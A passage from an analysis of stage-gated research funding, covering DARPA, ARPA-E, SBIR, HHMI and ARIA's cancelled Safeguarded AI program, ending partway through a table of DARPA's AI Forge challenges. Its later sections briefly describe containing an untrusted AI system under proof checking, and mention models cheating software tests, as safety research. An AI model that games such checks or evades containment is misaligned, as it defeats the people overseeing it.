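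Program managers' short appointments at DARPA make the hand-over harder. Richardson found that the agency had few ways to keep promoting a product after a program ended, especially once its manager had left. The study recommended matching managers' appointments to the length of their programs, rewarding staff and contractors for successful transitions, and sometimes continuing to look for a user after the program ended. A technology can also take a long time to be ready for hand-over. Winchell mentioned an optical atomic clock that took four successive attempts to mature enough for the private sector to take on.

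ARPA-E has an extra problem because its parent department doesn't buy most of the batteries, engines or solar panels that the agency hopes to improve. ARPA-E employs technology-to-market advisers, who help teams find likely customers, investors and partners during the research.

In 2020 ARPA-E also started SCALEUP, which offers larger awards to teams that did well in its earlier programs. Cunliff and Nguyen (2021) write in *Federal Energy RD&D* that an ordinary award of $3 million to $4 million is typically too small to solve the problems of manufacturing at scale. By January 2021, SCALEUP had chosen ten projects from 22 semi-finalists and given them a total of $70 million. Natron Energy received $19.9 million for sodium-ion batteries, and Bridger Photonics received $4.6 million for detecting methane leaks from the air. SCALEUP adds another stage to ARPA-E's funding, but the companies still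 need to find buyers for their products afterwards.

### How often DARPA's work reaches a user

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to find out how well the Pentagon turns research into equipment. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (GAO-16-5, 2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had some success with transition, but GAO could not give a reliable overall rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transition inconsistently across programs. The inconsistency arose partly because DARPA did not track the results well.

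GAO examined a random sample of ten programs and identified four factors that contributed to transition. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA, both of which were usually visible at the start. The other two, which appeared once the work was under way, were close cooperation with possible users and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

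Ten programs are too few to show how much each factor matters. Emphasizing demand also carries a risk, because a funder could raise its transition rate by choosing modest improvements that users already want. DARPA exists partly to develop things that users don't yet want, such as stealth, which the Air Force was reluctant to pursue.

The 150 programs also don't include any that DARPA stopped early. Suppose 60% of completed programs led to a transition, but DARPA had stopped a quarter of its programs before completion. Only 45% of the programs it started would have led to a transition. Someone planning a budget needs the lower figure, because the funder also pays for the programs it stops.

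Richardson avoided this problem for fiscal year 1991 by following all 18 new DARPA programs the study identified for that year. Twelve of them (67%) led to a transition. A comparison with commercial product development suggested that 18% to 25% would have been normal.

There are several reasons not to expect 67% from a typical DARPA program:

- Half of the 18 programs were unusually likely to transition. Five existed mainly to put a technology into military use, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Without these nine, the rate was 56%.
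- The study counted a product as a success if a major development program had adopted it, even if no soldier had used it yet.
- The products of the 1991 programs had a lower average impact than other DARPA products of the 1990s, so the programs may have taken fewer risks.
- With only 18 programs, chance alone could make the observed rate quite different from the long-run one. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 87%.

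But the study also found evidence that DARPA misses many of its own successes. The researchers' earlier list of the agency's transitions in the 1990s contained only half of those they later found by following the 1991 programs. Companies often don't mention DARPA when they sell a product, and the agency's managers leave before anyone uses it. A funder that wants to know its transition rate has to keep tracking projects for years after it stops funding them.

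GAO found similar gaps elsewhere in the Pentagon, reporting in 2013 that most of the military's special programs for transition did not track projects after the hand-over. It said this limited the information available about the final benefits. Hand-over is also uncertain, even in a program designed to achieve it. GAO found that half of 44 completed projects in the Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program had transitioned, but warned that it was too soon to judge the program as a whole.

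DARPA's response to the 2015 report suggests that the agency puts invention ahead of transition. GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess transition plans at its existing milestone reviews, train managers more, and share more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program and that training should fit each program's needs. By June 2018 DARPA planned no further action, so GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. However, DARPA had moved the staff who help managers find users into a team that reports directly to the director and deputy director.

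A regular assessment would add little work, because managers and directors already meet at these reviews. It would also give directors a chance to notice when a likely user has lost interest, while there is still time to find another.

### ARPA-E's first start-ups

Outsiders can compare companies that ARPA-E funded with similar companies that it did not. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, studied 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010, its first year of awards. Their data covered 1,287 US clean technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010.

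They compared the 25 start-ups with three groups: start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly "encouraged", start-ups funded by another Department of Energy office, and other clean technology start-ups. They adjusted for each company's age, field, prior patents and prior venture capital. These adjustments matter because 56% of ARPA-E's start-ups had raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants.

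From 2011 to 2014, ARPA-E's start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). Neither the rejected applicants nor the companies funded by the other office had a similar advantage, so the difference doesn't seem to come simply from applying to ARPA-E or from receiving federal money.

ARPA-E's help may have made the companies more inventive, or its program directors may have picked companies that were already inventive. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Program directors may also have encouraged teams to file more patents, which the agency likes to publicize. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that called for ARPA-E's creation, told Physics Today that people sometimes file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss.

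The business results were less clear. ARPA-E's start-ups were not significantly more likely than similar companies to survive until 2019, or to be sold or listed on a stock market, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital by 2017. But with only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a large effect. In the matched comparison, ARPA-E's start-ups raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.1. That range includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect and a very large benefit.

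ARPA-E's start-ups did significantly better than the rejected applicants, who raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other clean technology start-ups after the adjustments. This could mean that ARPA-E rescued companies that would otherwise have struggled, or that it recognized and rejected the weaker applicants.

An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew out of agency-funded university research. The best-known was QuantumScape, a battery company from Stanford University, which in late 2020 was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first program directors, calculated that the study's total of $984 million in venture capital would nearly double if it included QuantumScape, four other spin-offs (three from universities and one from a large company) and some investments the study had missed.

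Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, so that it compared similar ones. This is reasonable, because adding only ARPA-E's spin-offs would bias the comparison in the agency's favour. A fair test would also need spin-offs from similar university research that ARPA-E did not fund. But if ARPA-E's greatest successes come from universities, a study of existing start-ups will underestimate the agency's overall effect, however carefully it chooses the comparison groups.

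Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, made a different defence. He said that the agency's job was to research breakthrough technologies, not to create businesses, and that good technologies still needed a market. A carbon tax, clean energy standards or government purchases could help provide one. The defence is fair to the agency's staff, who control none of those policies, but a result is still worth less to the public if nobody uses it.

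### Follow-on funding

ARPA-E often points to the private money its projects attract after an award. Figures from Hart and Kearney (2017), in *ARPA-E*, and Cunliff and Nguyen show how the total grew:

| | February 2017 | March 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARPA-E funding | About $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Projects funded | 580 | More than 1,000 |
| Private follow-on funding | More than $1.8 billion | More than $4.9 billion |
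| New companies formed by project teams | 56 | 88 |
| Follow-on funding per ARPA-E dollar | About $1.20 | About $1.90 |

These large sums don't show how much of the investment ARPA-E caused. Some teams would have raised money without the agency, as many of its first start-ups had already done. Nobody knows what share investors would have provided anyway, but if it were 80% of the $4.9 billion, ARPA-E's contribution would be about $1 billion.

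The rise from $1.20 to $1.90 per dollar doesn't show that the agency improved either. Older projects had four more years to raise money, and the running total still includes money invested in companies that later failed. The money was also concentrated in 177 projects, less than 18% of all projects. This is normal for high-risk research, but a few large investments can therefore change the figure considerably.

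Hart and Kearney claim that companies funded by ARPA-E raise more private capital than other clean energy start-ups, and are especially likely to be among the top 10% of fundraisers. This need not contradict the later start-up study, whose best estimate also favoured ARPA-E but was not statistically significant. Both results are hard to interpret because an agency that chooses promising companies will appear successful even if its funding has no effect.

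Danielson also compared ARPA-E's $3.3 billion of total funding with the $8.5 billion value of three companies that grew from its projects. He said this could "loosely" be considered a 19% annual return on taxpayers' money. But shareholders own those companies, and other investors also paid to build them. Danielson's own firm, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, had invested in one of the three, QuantumScape. His argument that a few very large successes matter more than the average project is stronger, and it is also why an average across 25 start-ups may be of little use to a funder.

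### Small early grants and larger later ones

To find out whether awards cause success, a researcher needs to compare companies that were about equally good but were treated differently. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found such companies in the Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds small companies in two phases. Phase 1 awards are usually about $150,000, and winners can apply about nine months later for a $1 million Phase 2 award.

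Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate decision sets the number of awards. If there is money for two awards, the companies ranked second and third may be almost equally good, but only the second-ranked company gets a grant. Howell compared winners and losers near the cutoff between them and took account of their rank, so any jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the award.

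*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft, reports that Phase 1 awards raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The awards also increased patents and revenue, with stronger effects for companies that had more trouble raising money. Howell doubts that the awards worked mainly as a seal of approval for investors. The money seems to have helped companies build and test prototypes.

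The larger awards had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Howell's summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, gives a likely reason. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. Companies could not apply if they had changed their business strategy or investors owned more than half of the company. The rules therefore kept out many of the companies that had made the most progress.

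If a $150,000 award raises a company's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, the government spends about $1.7 million for each additional company that gets it. A $1 million award would have to raise the chance by 60 points to match that.

This is somewhat encouraging for a funder running seedlings. A modest award can help a young company even if the funder never pays for a second stage, because private investors may take over. The study also suggests asking at each gate whether the team still needs the money. Keeping a team in the program achieves little if someone else is ready to fund its work, and a team that leaves with a private investor may be a success that the funder records as a dropout.

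But Howell's study tested only one set of Phase 2 rules, on companies that chose to apply under them, so its results don't show that large later phases are wasteful in general. For example, nobody could have built Have Blue for $150,000, and private investors had no reason to fund it. A funder that let successful companies change their plans and still apply might get a better result. The method also measures the effect on companies near the award line, so it can't show how much a grant helped the highest-ranked ones.

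Phase 1 also has a different purpose from a seedling. Howell measured whether the award helped the company, not whether it helped the funder decide what to pay for next.

Later research on the Air Force's part of the same program directly examined whether the military adopted the results. In 2018, the Air Force began running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it needed, alongside its conventional competitions on narrow topics. Companies that won an open competition produced more patents as a result, and their chances of raising venture capital and of having the military adopt their technology increased. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, according to Howell's summary.

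This is compatible with GAO's finding that military demand helps transition, even though the military itself chose the narrow topics. A detailed request, such as one for a new conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, doesn't guarantee that anyone has the money or authority to buy the result. The open competitions also attracted more newcomers to defence work and let companies pursue civilian and military customers at the same time. A funder that wants its results to reach users should therefore look for a buyer early but be wary of letting that buyer specify the solution.

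## What frequent gates do to exploratory research

The worked example assumed that researchers propose the same ideas whatever happens at the gate. In practice, a team that expects a review in a year can choose work that is likely to look good by then.

### A two-period model

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how to reward someone for trying new methods. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use a conventional method, whose chance of success is known, or a new one, whose chance is unknown. The new method is less likely to work at first, but an early success would mean it is probably better than the conventional one.

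Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conventional method works half the time, while a new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice can expect one success. One who tries the new method first, then repeats it if it works or returns to the conventional method if it fails, can expect 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes. Exploring is the better plan, even though its first attempt is more likely to fail.

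| First period, second period | Conventional method | Exploring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success, success | 25% | 40% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

The funder sees only the results, not which method the researcher used. A bonus for success in the first period encourages the conventional method, which succeeds 50% of the time in that period, compared with 40% for exploring. A bonus for two successes in a row encourages exploring. Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success on its own, and a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

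If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even reward early failure. That reward could also pay someone who did no work, so the funder has to combine it with a reward for later success.

Now suppose the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period. It will drop 60% of explorers but only 50% of those who use the conventional method, so a researcher who mainly wants to keep the laboratory open will choose the conventional method. The funder can then expect at most one success instead of 1.1, even if it gives the money to another team each time it drops one.

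Gates can still be useful, because the threat of losing funding discourages people from doing too little work. Manso finds that this threat can help if researchers already like the new method. But if the new method is harder or less pleasant than the conventional one, the threat pushes them towards the conventional one. The funder may then do better to promise in advance to continue after a failure, even if it would later prefer to stop.

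Manso also finds that a series of short contracts motivates exploration less well than one long contract, and sometimes can't motivate it at all, because the funder can't promise to reward a success that comes later. But researchers need prompt feedback to know when to change methods. A funder can provide both a long commitment and prompt feedback by reviewing work often but deciding less often whether to stop it.

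The model fits some DARPA programs poorly because it assumes the researcher can succeed with the conventional method. Slight improvements to existing aircraft, for example, could not have met Have Blue's radar target. If the conventional method in the example could meet the first target only 10% of the time, the same gate would favour the new method. A hard target can discourage safe work, as long as the team can't persuade the funder to lower it.

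Manso and Florian Ederer also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. According to Manso's summary, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success effectively motivated innovation. But a volunteer in an experiment has much less at stake than a scientist who runs a laboratory.

### Biologists on long and short funding

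*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested the theory on working scientists by comparing biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, with similar biologists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US biomedical research.

HHMI usually appointed a scientist for five years and allowed complete changes of direction. If it did not renew the appointment, it paid for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project, and stopped if the agency did not renew it.

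In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on the third anyway, and later said that his funding would have ended if he had not produced good data in time. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. A manager who met him every quarter would probably have noticed the change of plan and might have stopped it.

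Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They used prize winners because they had no data on the scientists HHMI narrowly rejected, who would have made the best comparison. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding and other characteristics, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

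By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's paper output by 39%. The increase was 55% for papers among the most-cited 5% in their year, and 97% for those in the top 1%. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 215%. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones.

They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than anything they had written before their appointment. This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because they published more papers of every kind. The 35% estimate also doesn't use changes over time. In a similar estimate by Azoulay and colleagues, total output was about 25% higher, so the share of weak papers was only slightly larger.

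For three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was almost the same, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder comparing the groups at an 18-month gate would have seen no benefit from HHMI's more patient approach.

The comparison has several limits:

- HHMI's selection panels may have recognized scientists who were about to try something new and would have done so anyway.
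- HHMI gave its scientists generous research budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH scientists.
- HHMI offered long terms, freedom to change direction, expert feedback and a soft landing all together, so the study can't show which of these mattered.
- All the scientists were exceptional, and the same terms might work less well for others.

The study therefore supports patient funding for outstanding researchers, but it can't show that lengthening DARPA's phases would have the same effect. Longer grants also don't guarantee bolder work. NIH reviewers often wanted a lot of preliminary evidence, so many applicants proposed research that was already well advanced.

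### The dispute over DARPA's reviews

Computer scientists made a similar complaint about DARPA under Tether, its director from 2001 to 2009. *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing on 12 May that year, describes their objection that DARPA was deciding whether to continue individual projects every 12 to 18 months. The committee's staff called that interval short for fundamental research.

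Six days earlier, Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, two senior computer scientists, had made the same case in a *Science* editorial, which the committee reprinted. They argued that go/no-go reviews, more secrecy and restrictions on foreign researchers were discouraging universities from working with DARPA. In their view, the agency was moving from leading-edge research to turning existing research into usable technology. Stephen Keckler, an academic with DARPA funding, made a milder complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. He said renewal every two years was "a very short horizon" for university researchers.

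DARPA's own figures confirmed that universities were getting less money. Its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total.

The reviews were only one possible cause. DARPA said it was doing more classified work, which universities generally avoid, and that several programs had moved from research to product development. Congress had also ended a program that included about $11 million for universities. University funding fell by about $16 million in cyber security, where secrecy had increased, and by about $20 million in intelligent software, where DARPA said the basic research was finished. These three changes account for about $47 million of the $91 million decline. Leonard Kleinrock, an internet pioneer, turned down DARPA money because the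 agency would let him employ only American graduate students.

These figures also can't show whether the remaining university teams chose safer projects. The evidence that they did comes mainly from researchers' accounts. Wolfgang Porod of the University of Notre Dame told the *New York Times* that DARPA was "after deliverables" and that basic research "gets squeezed out". He and his colleagues were well placed to see the effect, but they also had an interest in getting more money with fewer conditions.

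DARPA replied that it had always funded a mix of short and long projects. A spokeswoman said "the key is a focus on high-risk, high-payoff research", and that the threat of terrorism and the war in Iraq justified more work on quick prototypes. Robert Kahn, who had worked at DARPA and helped design the internet's basic protocol, agreed that times had changed.

At the hearing, Tether challenged his critics to name areas DARPA was neglecting. The chairman asked the two critics testifying to answer in writing, according to the Computing Research Association's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005). The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that they offered no examples on the spot, and that Tether took this as proof his priorities were right. The association, which speaks for computing researchers, objected in its *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science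 Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) that this report misrepresented the hearing.

Tether's challenge was a fair test of whether DARPA had abandoned a subject, but a poor test of whether its reviews made researchers cautious, because a scientist who never proposes a risky project has no rejected application to show. Tether had told the committee in 2003 that DARPA was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited". That shortage gave the agency a particular reason to worry about discouraging proposals.

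DARPA still uses gates at about the same interval as it did under Tether, whatever his successors changed. The first phase of PROSE lasts 15 months, and PENG's first contract option comes after 18 months. But both programs aim at a specified device or method, and a short phase is easier to defend for such work than for open-ended research.

### Why gates can also encourage risk

Gates can make funders bolder, because a funder that can stop a project can take more risk in choosing what to start. The idea in the worked example was worth trying only because the funder could stop after a failed seedling. But gates can also make researchers more cautious, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

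ARPA-E offers some support for this defence. Its program directors can end projects, and they often chose proposals that one reviewer admired and another disliked. But nobody knows whether they would have chosen differently if they couldn't end projects.

Despite its reputation for patience, HHMI also ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Together, the two reviews removed about 39% of the scientists, compared with the 5% to 11% of projects that ARPA-E ended early, though the HHMI figure covers a much longer period.

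The difference was that HHMI was lenient about results at the first review and demanding at the second, which is close to the optimal policy in Manso's model. At the first review, a scientist's chance of renewal had no clear relationship to the number of papers published. Investigators believed the reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started new projects with uncertain results. At the second review, scientists with more papers were more likely to be renewed, and papers in the top 1% counted for about twice as much as papers in general.

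A 12-month review need not push researchers towards safe work if reviewers judge whether the team has learned something important and don't require success until later. The harder question is whether researchers can expect their careers to survive if their project is stopped.

### Stopping the project without punishing the team

Stopping a project saves money whether or not it harms the researchers. They may lose staff, momentum and reputation, and they know this when they choose what to propose. HHMI's two years of further funding reduced some of these losses by letting scientists keep their laboratories open while they looked for another funder.

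Such protection can be cheap compared with a full program. In the worked example, 74% of seedlings fail. Giving each failed team another $0.5 million to finish its analysis and find new work would cost an average of $0.37 million per idea and reduce the value of staging from $6.3 million to about $5.9 million. The payment would cover its cost if it encouraged ideas worth 3% more when they succeed. It would not be worth its cost if it mainly attracted teams that wanted the payment, so the funder needs to know how a team failed.

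Suppose two PENG teams fail to edit DARPA's chosen proteins. One shows with careful experiments that its chemistry poisons the cells, while the other never gets its measurements to work. DARPA might reasonably stop both projects. But the first team has ruled out an approach and saved others from trying it, so the failure should not count against its next proposal.

To make this distinction, reviewers at a gate have to assess the project and the team separately. They should decide whether to continue the project based on how likely it now is to succeed and what finishing it would cost. The team's reputation should depend on whether it ran the risky test it had promised, ran it competently and reported the result honestly. A team that switched to an easier problem would do well on an ordinary milestone but badly on this second measure.

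Judging a team's work is harder than checking a number. Almost any team can claim to have learned something, so it helps to agree beforehand, as with a seedling, which results would count against the idea. The funder also needs reviewers who understand the work. HHMI's scientists published 29 papers on average in their first five years but could submit only five for review, and they had to defend their work in person before a panel of leading scientists. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that HHMI could maintain the quality of this feedback in a much larger program, because the feedback takes so much of the reviewers' time.

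Even good reviewers can't see everything a team did. In Manso's model, a funder with a clearer view of the researcher's choices should rely more on those choices and less on results, but should ignore results only if its view is perfect. A funder that judged learning alone would eventually pay for a lot of careful work that leads nowhere, so it still has to reward later success.

Researchers also have to believe that the funder will tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30% to show the team that it wanted risky experiments, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said the team was still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%, which would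 not have removed that fear.

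## Alignment research already funded in stages

ARIA, the British agency, has made the clearest attempt so far to fund AI safety research in stages. It paid several teams to plan a large research effort, then cancelled it before choosing a winner, although nobody had shown that the plans were bad. DARPA has since started AI Forge, a program that funds one-year university projects on making AI systems understandable, controllable and secure.

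### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has a budget of £59 million. In its call for the first stage, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA described the program's aim as getting useful work from a powerful AI system without having to trust it.

Suppose the task is to run part of a power grid. Human experts, helped by AI assistants, would write a mathematical model of the grid and define precisely what counts as safe. A more powerful AI system, locked inside a secure environment, would then design a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets that definition. A separate program would check the proof. Because any model of the real world is uncertain, the check might only put an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe result. If that limit was too high, the system would reject the plan and switch to a more cautious backup. The guarantee would still depend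 on the experts' model being right.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 builds tools for writing models and checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to adapt the most advanced AI models to four jobs: building models of the world, reasoning from them consistently, verifying safety and training controllers. Technical Area 3 was to try the method in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare.

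In Technical Area 2, ARIA also wanted to show that verified controllers could perform better than unverified ones as well as fail less often. This was meant to answer anyone who accepted that safety might one day be defined mathematically but doubted that training an AI system to meet the definition would ever be profitable.

### A small competition before a large award

ARIA planned to fund Technical Area 2 in two phases:

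| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | £1 million in total | £18 million |
| Who receives it | Up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff | One nonprofit organization based in the UK |
| Length | 3.5 months | About two years, to the end of 2027 |
| Task | Write a full bid for Phase 2 | Carry out all the research in Technical Area 2 |

Phase 1 would take about 5% of the money. ARIA hoped this phase would let more teams prepare a thoughtful bid and make the large award less risky. By June 2025, ARIA had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1, according to its call for the second phase, *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

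Phase 1 paid for a plan, whereas a DARPA seedling pays for an experiment. Most of the plan was about the organization rather than the science. ARIA allowed bidders up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for organizational ones, such as who would sit on the board, how the organization would protect its work from theft, and who would decide whether to release a model. ARIA thought the results could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the research directly because it didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards, though either could set up a separate nonprofit to host it.

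Bidders also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, who could make their money conditional on ARIA's award. DARPA similarly demanded Air Force backing before it built Have Blue, though ARIA asked for co-funders rather than a future customer.

One technical question came closer to a feasibility test. Bidders had to choose measures of progress and record how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them. They then had to forecast how the scores would change over two years, both through their own work and through general improvements in AI. A good answer would show how much ARIA's money would add to what AI companies were going to achieve anyway.

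No individual team could pass or fail Phase 1. Anyone could bid for Phase 2, and ARIA offered late applicants meetings with the program's leaders, but no money. The only gate was ARIA's decision whether to spend the £18 million, and it warned in the first call that it might "choose to fund zero teams".

The decision on the Phase 2 award was also the last easy chance to stop. The Phase 2 call included technical milestones and quarterly reports but no further funding phase. The winner might be a new organization that had just hired a chief executive and researchers, so ending the award halfway would have been much more disruptive than never making it.

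### Why ARIA dropped Phase 2

Bids were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA intended to announce its choice by December, but it abandoned the selection. The program director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November.

He said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations, and the pattern held across the last four or five models. He now expected AI companies to soon produce many of the capabilities that Technical Area 2 was meant to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when he had designed the program.

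By Dalrymple's account, he still meant to finish the selection, although he told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could depart from the process so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

Six months earlier, ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, yet the person running the selection had not thought of stopping it early. McGrath and colleagues recommend that someone other than a project's originator review it, and here a colleague did prompt the decision to stop. But Dalrymple already doubted the award, so the episode doesn't show what ARIA would do with a director who wanted to continue. The account also comes from ARIA itself, which was pleased with the decision.

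### An option that lost its value

ARIA's decision not to fund Phase 2 was like letting a stock option lapse after the share price has fallen. Phase 2 would still have cost £18 million, but the research it would buy was worth less because somebody else seemed likely to do much of it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any team performing badly. Let V be the value of having the new capabilities, p the chance that ARIA's team would produce them, and q the chance that AI companies would produce them in time without ARIA. If the two chances are independent, Phase 2 is worth, in millions of pounds,

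V × p × (1 − q) − 18.

Suppose V is £100 million and p is 40%, both invented figures:

| Chance that others succeed anyway (q) | Value of Phase 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | £14 million |
| 40% | £6 million |
| 55% | £0 |
| 70% | −£6 million |

The team is equally good in every row. A director who raises his estimate of q from 20% to 70% should cancel the award, even if he admired the bids.

At least three objections apply to using this reasoning for ARIA's decision. One is that better AI models would also have helped ARIA's team, which was supposed to build on them. If q is 70% but faster tools raise the team's chance of success from 40% to 60%, Phase 2 breaks even again. ARIA had anticipated this and asked bidders how they would use increasingly automated research to speed up their own. It gave up the chance to use their answers when it stopped early.

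The evidence also came mainly from software. The METR results that ARIA published with the interview track how well AI systems do software research and development. Technical Area 2 needed models of physical systems such as power grids, where experiments are slower and data may be scarce. Rapid progress in programming makes progress in modeling these systems more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

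The most serious objection concerns governance. ARIA wanted a nonprofit with strong security and an independent board to control these capabilities. Dalrymple argued that the capabilities would arrive by default, probably from companies that ARIA's own rules barred from hosting the research. That would not create the nonprofit, so if ARIA still believed what it had written in April about the danger of misuse, half of the reason for Phase 2 remained. The interview doesn't address this.

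None of these objections shows that the decision was wrong, but they do mean that it could have been a false stop.

It is also doubtful that Phase 1 contributed much to the decision. The news that changed Dalrymple's mind came from outside, and ARIA could have waited for it without spending anything. Phase 1 did prepare several teams, so ARIA could have started work in early 2026 if AI progress had been slower. That was a reasonable use of £1 million, but it depended on keeping the £18 million separate. If ARIA had awarded all the money to one team in the spring of 2025, it would have had to break up a working organization to reach the same result.

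Some of the burden of this flexibility fell on the bidders. A team without Phase 1 money could have spent months on a long application and on persuading other funders to pledge £3.6 million. ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody, but bidders would naturally have taken this to mean that no bid might be good enough. A funder that may cancel because of outside events should say so in the call and list the events it is watching.

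### What replaced it

The cancellation left gaps elsewhere in the program. Under the original plan, the winning team would have approved the requirements for the software tools in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027. Cancelling one of several rival teams would not have left these gaps.

ARIA turned the former Technical Area 3 into a new Technical Area 2 for applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. The page still lists a total budget of £59 million, which suggests that the £18 million stayed in the program. It does not include how ARIA divided the money or what happened to the Phase 1 teams.

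Dalrymple wanted to expand Technical Area 1 so that its tools could check software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems. As a demonstration, he suggested a firewall mathematically proven secure, to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. HACMS, a DARPA program, had shown a decade earlier that software proved correct in this way could be meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

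He gave two reasons for the change. Software gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure, which matters if AI will transform society sooner than he had expected. And as AI systems take on longer research tasks, people will need better tools to check their work. ARIA plans to release its tools openly, so AI companies can also use them in training. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, including those the tests leave out.

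This plan benefits from the trend that undermined the old one, because ARIA's tools become more useful if AI companies build models that are better at writing proofs. A funder in a fast-moving field can look for projects that become more valuable when outsiders make progress.

In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security software backed by machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate "red team" attacks each finished system. ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. For the batch that closes on 31 October 2026, it promised decisions by 30 November and said it might make no awards.

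ARIA's funding page doesn't make a team's funding depend on each eight-week sprint, and the quarterly review is for new applicants. If the sprints serve only to give feedback, they fit Manso's advice to review exploratory work often but decide less often whether to stop it. Like DARPA's choice of proteins in PENG, the red team is a stronger safeguard than a demonstration chosen by the developers. An attack on a finished system can reveal a false assumption that the proof relied on.

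### AI Forge

DARPA announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. It developed the program with the National Science Foundation and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The partners want to support research that matters for national security but has no immediate commercial use, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026).

In January 2026 they had brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the main problems. The result was 15 challenges in three areas, which the accompanying report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out:

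| AI interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling causal interpretability for predictive diagnostics | Verifiable steerability of AI models | Resilience to training data compromise |
| Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | AI provenance for agile and reliable deployment | Defending interactive AI from adaptive adversaries |
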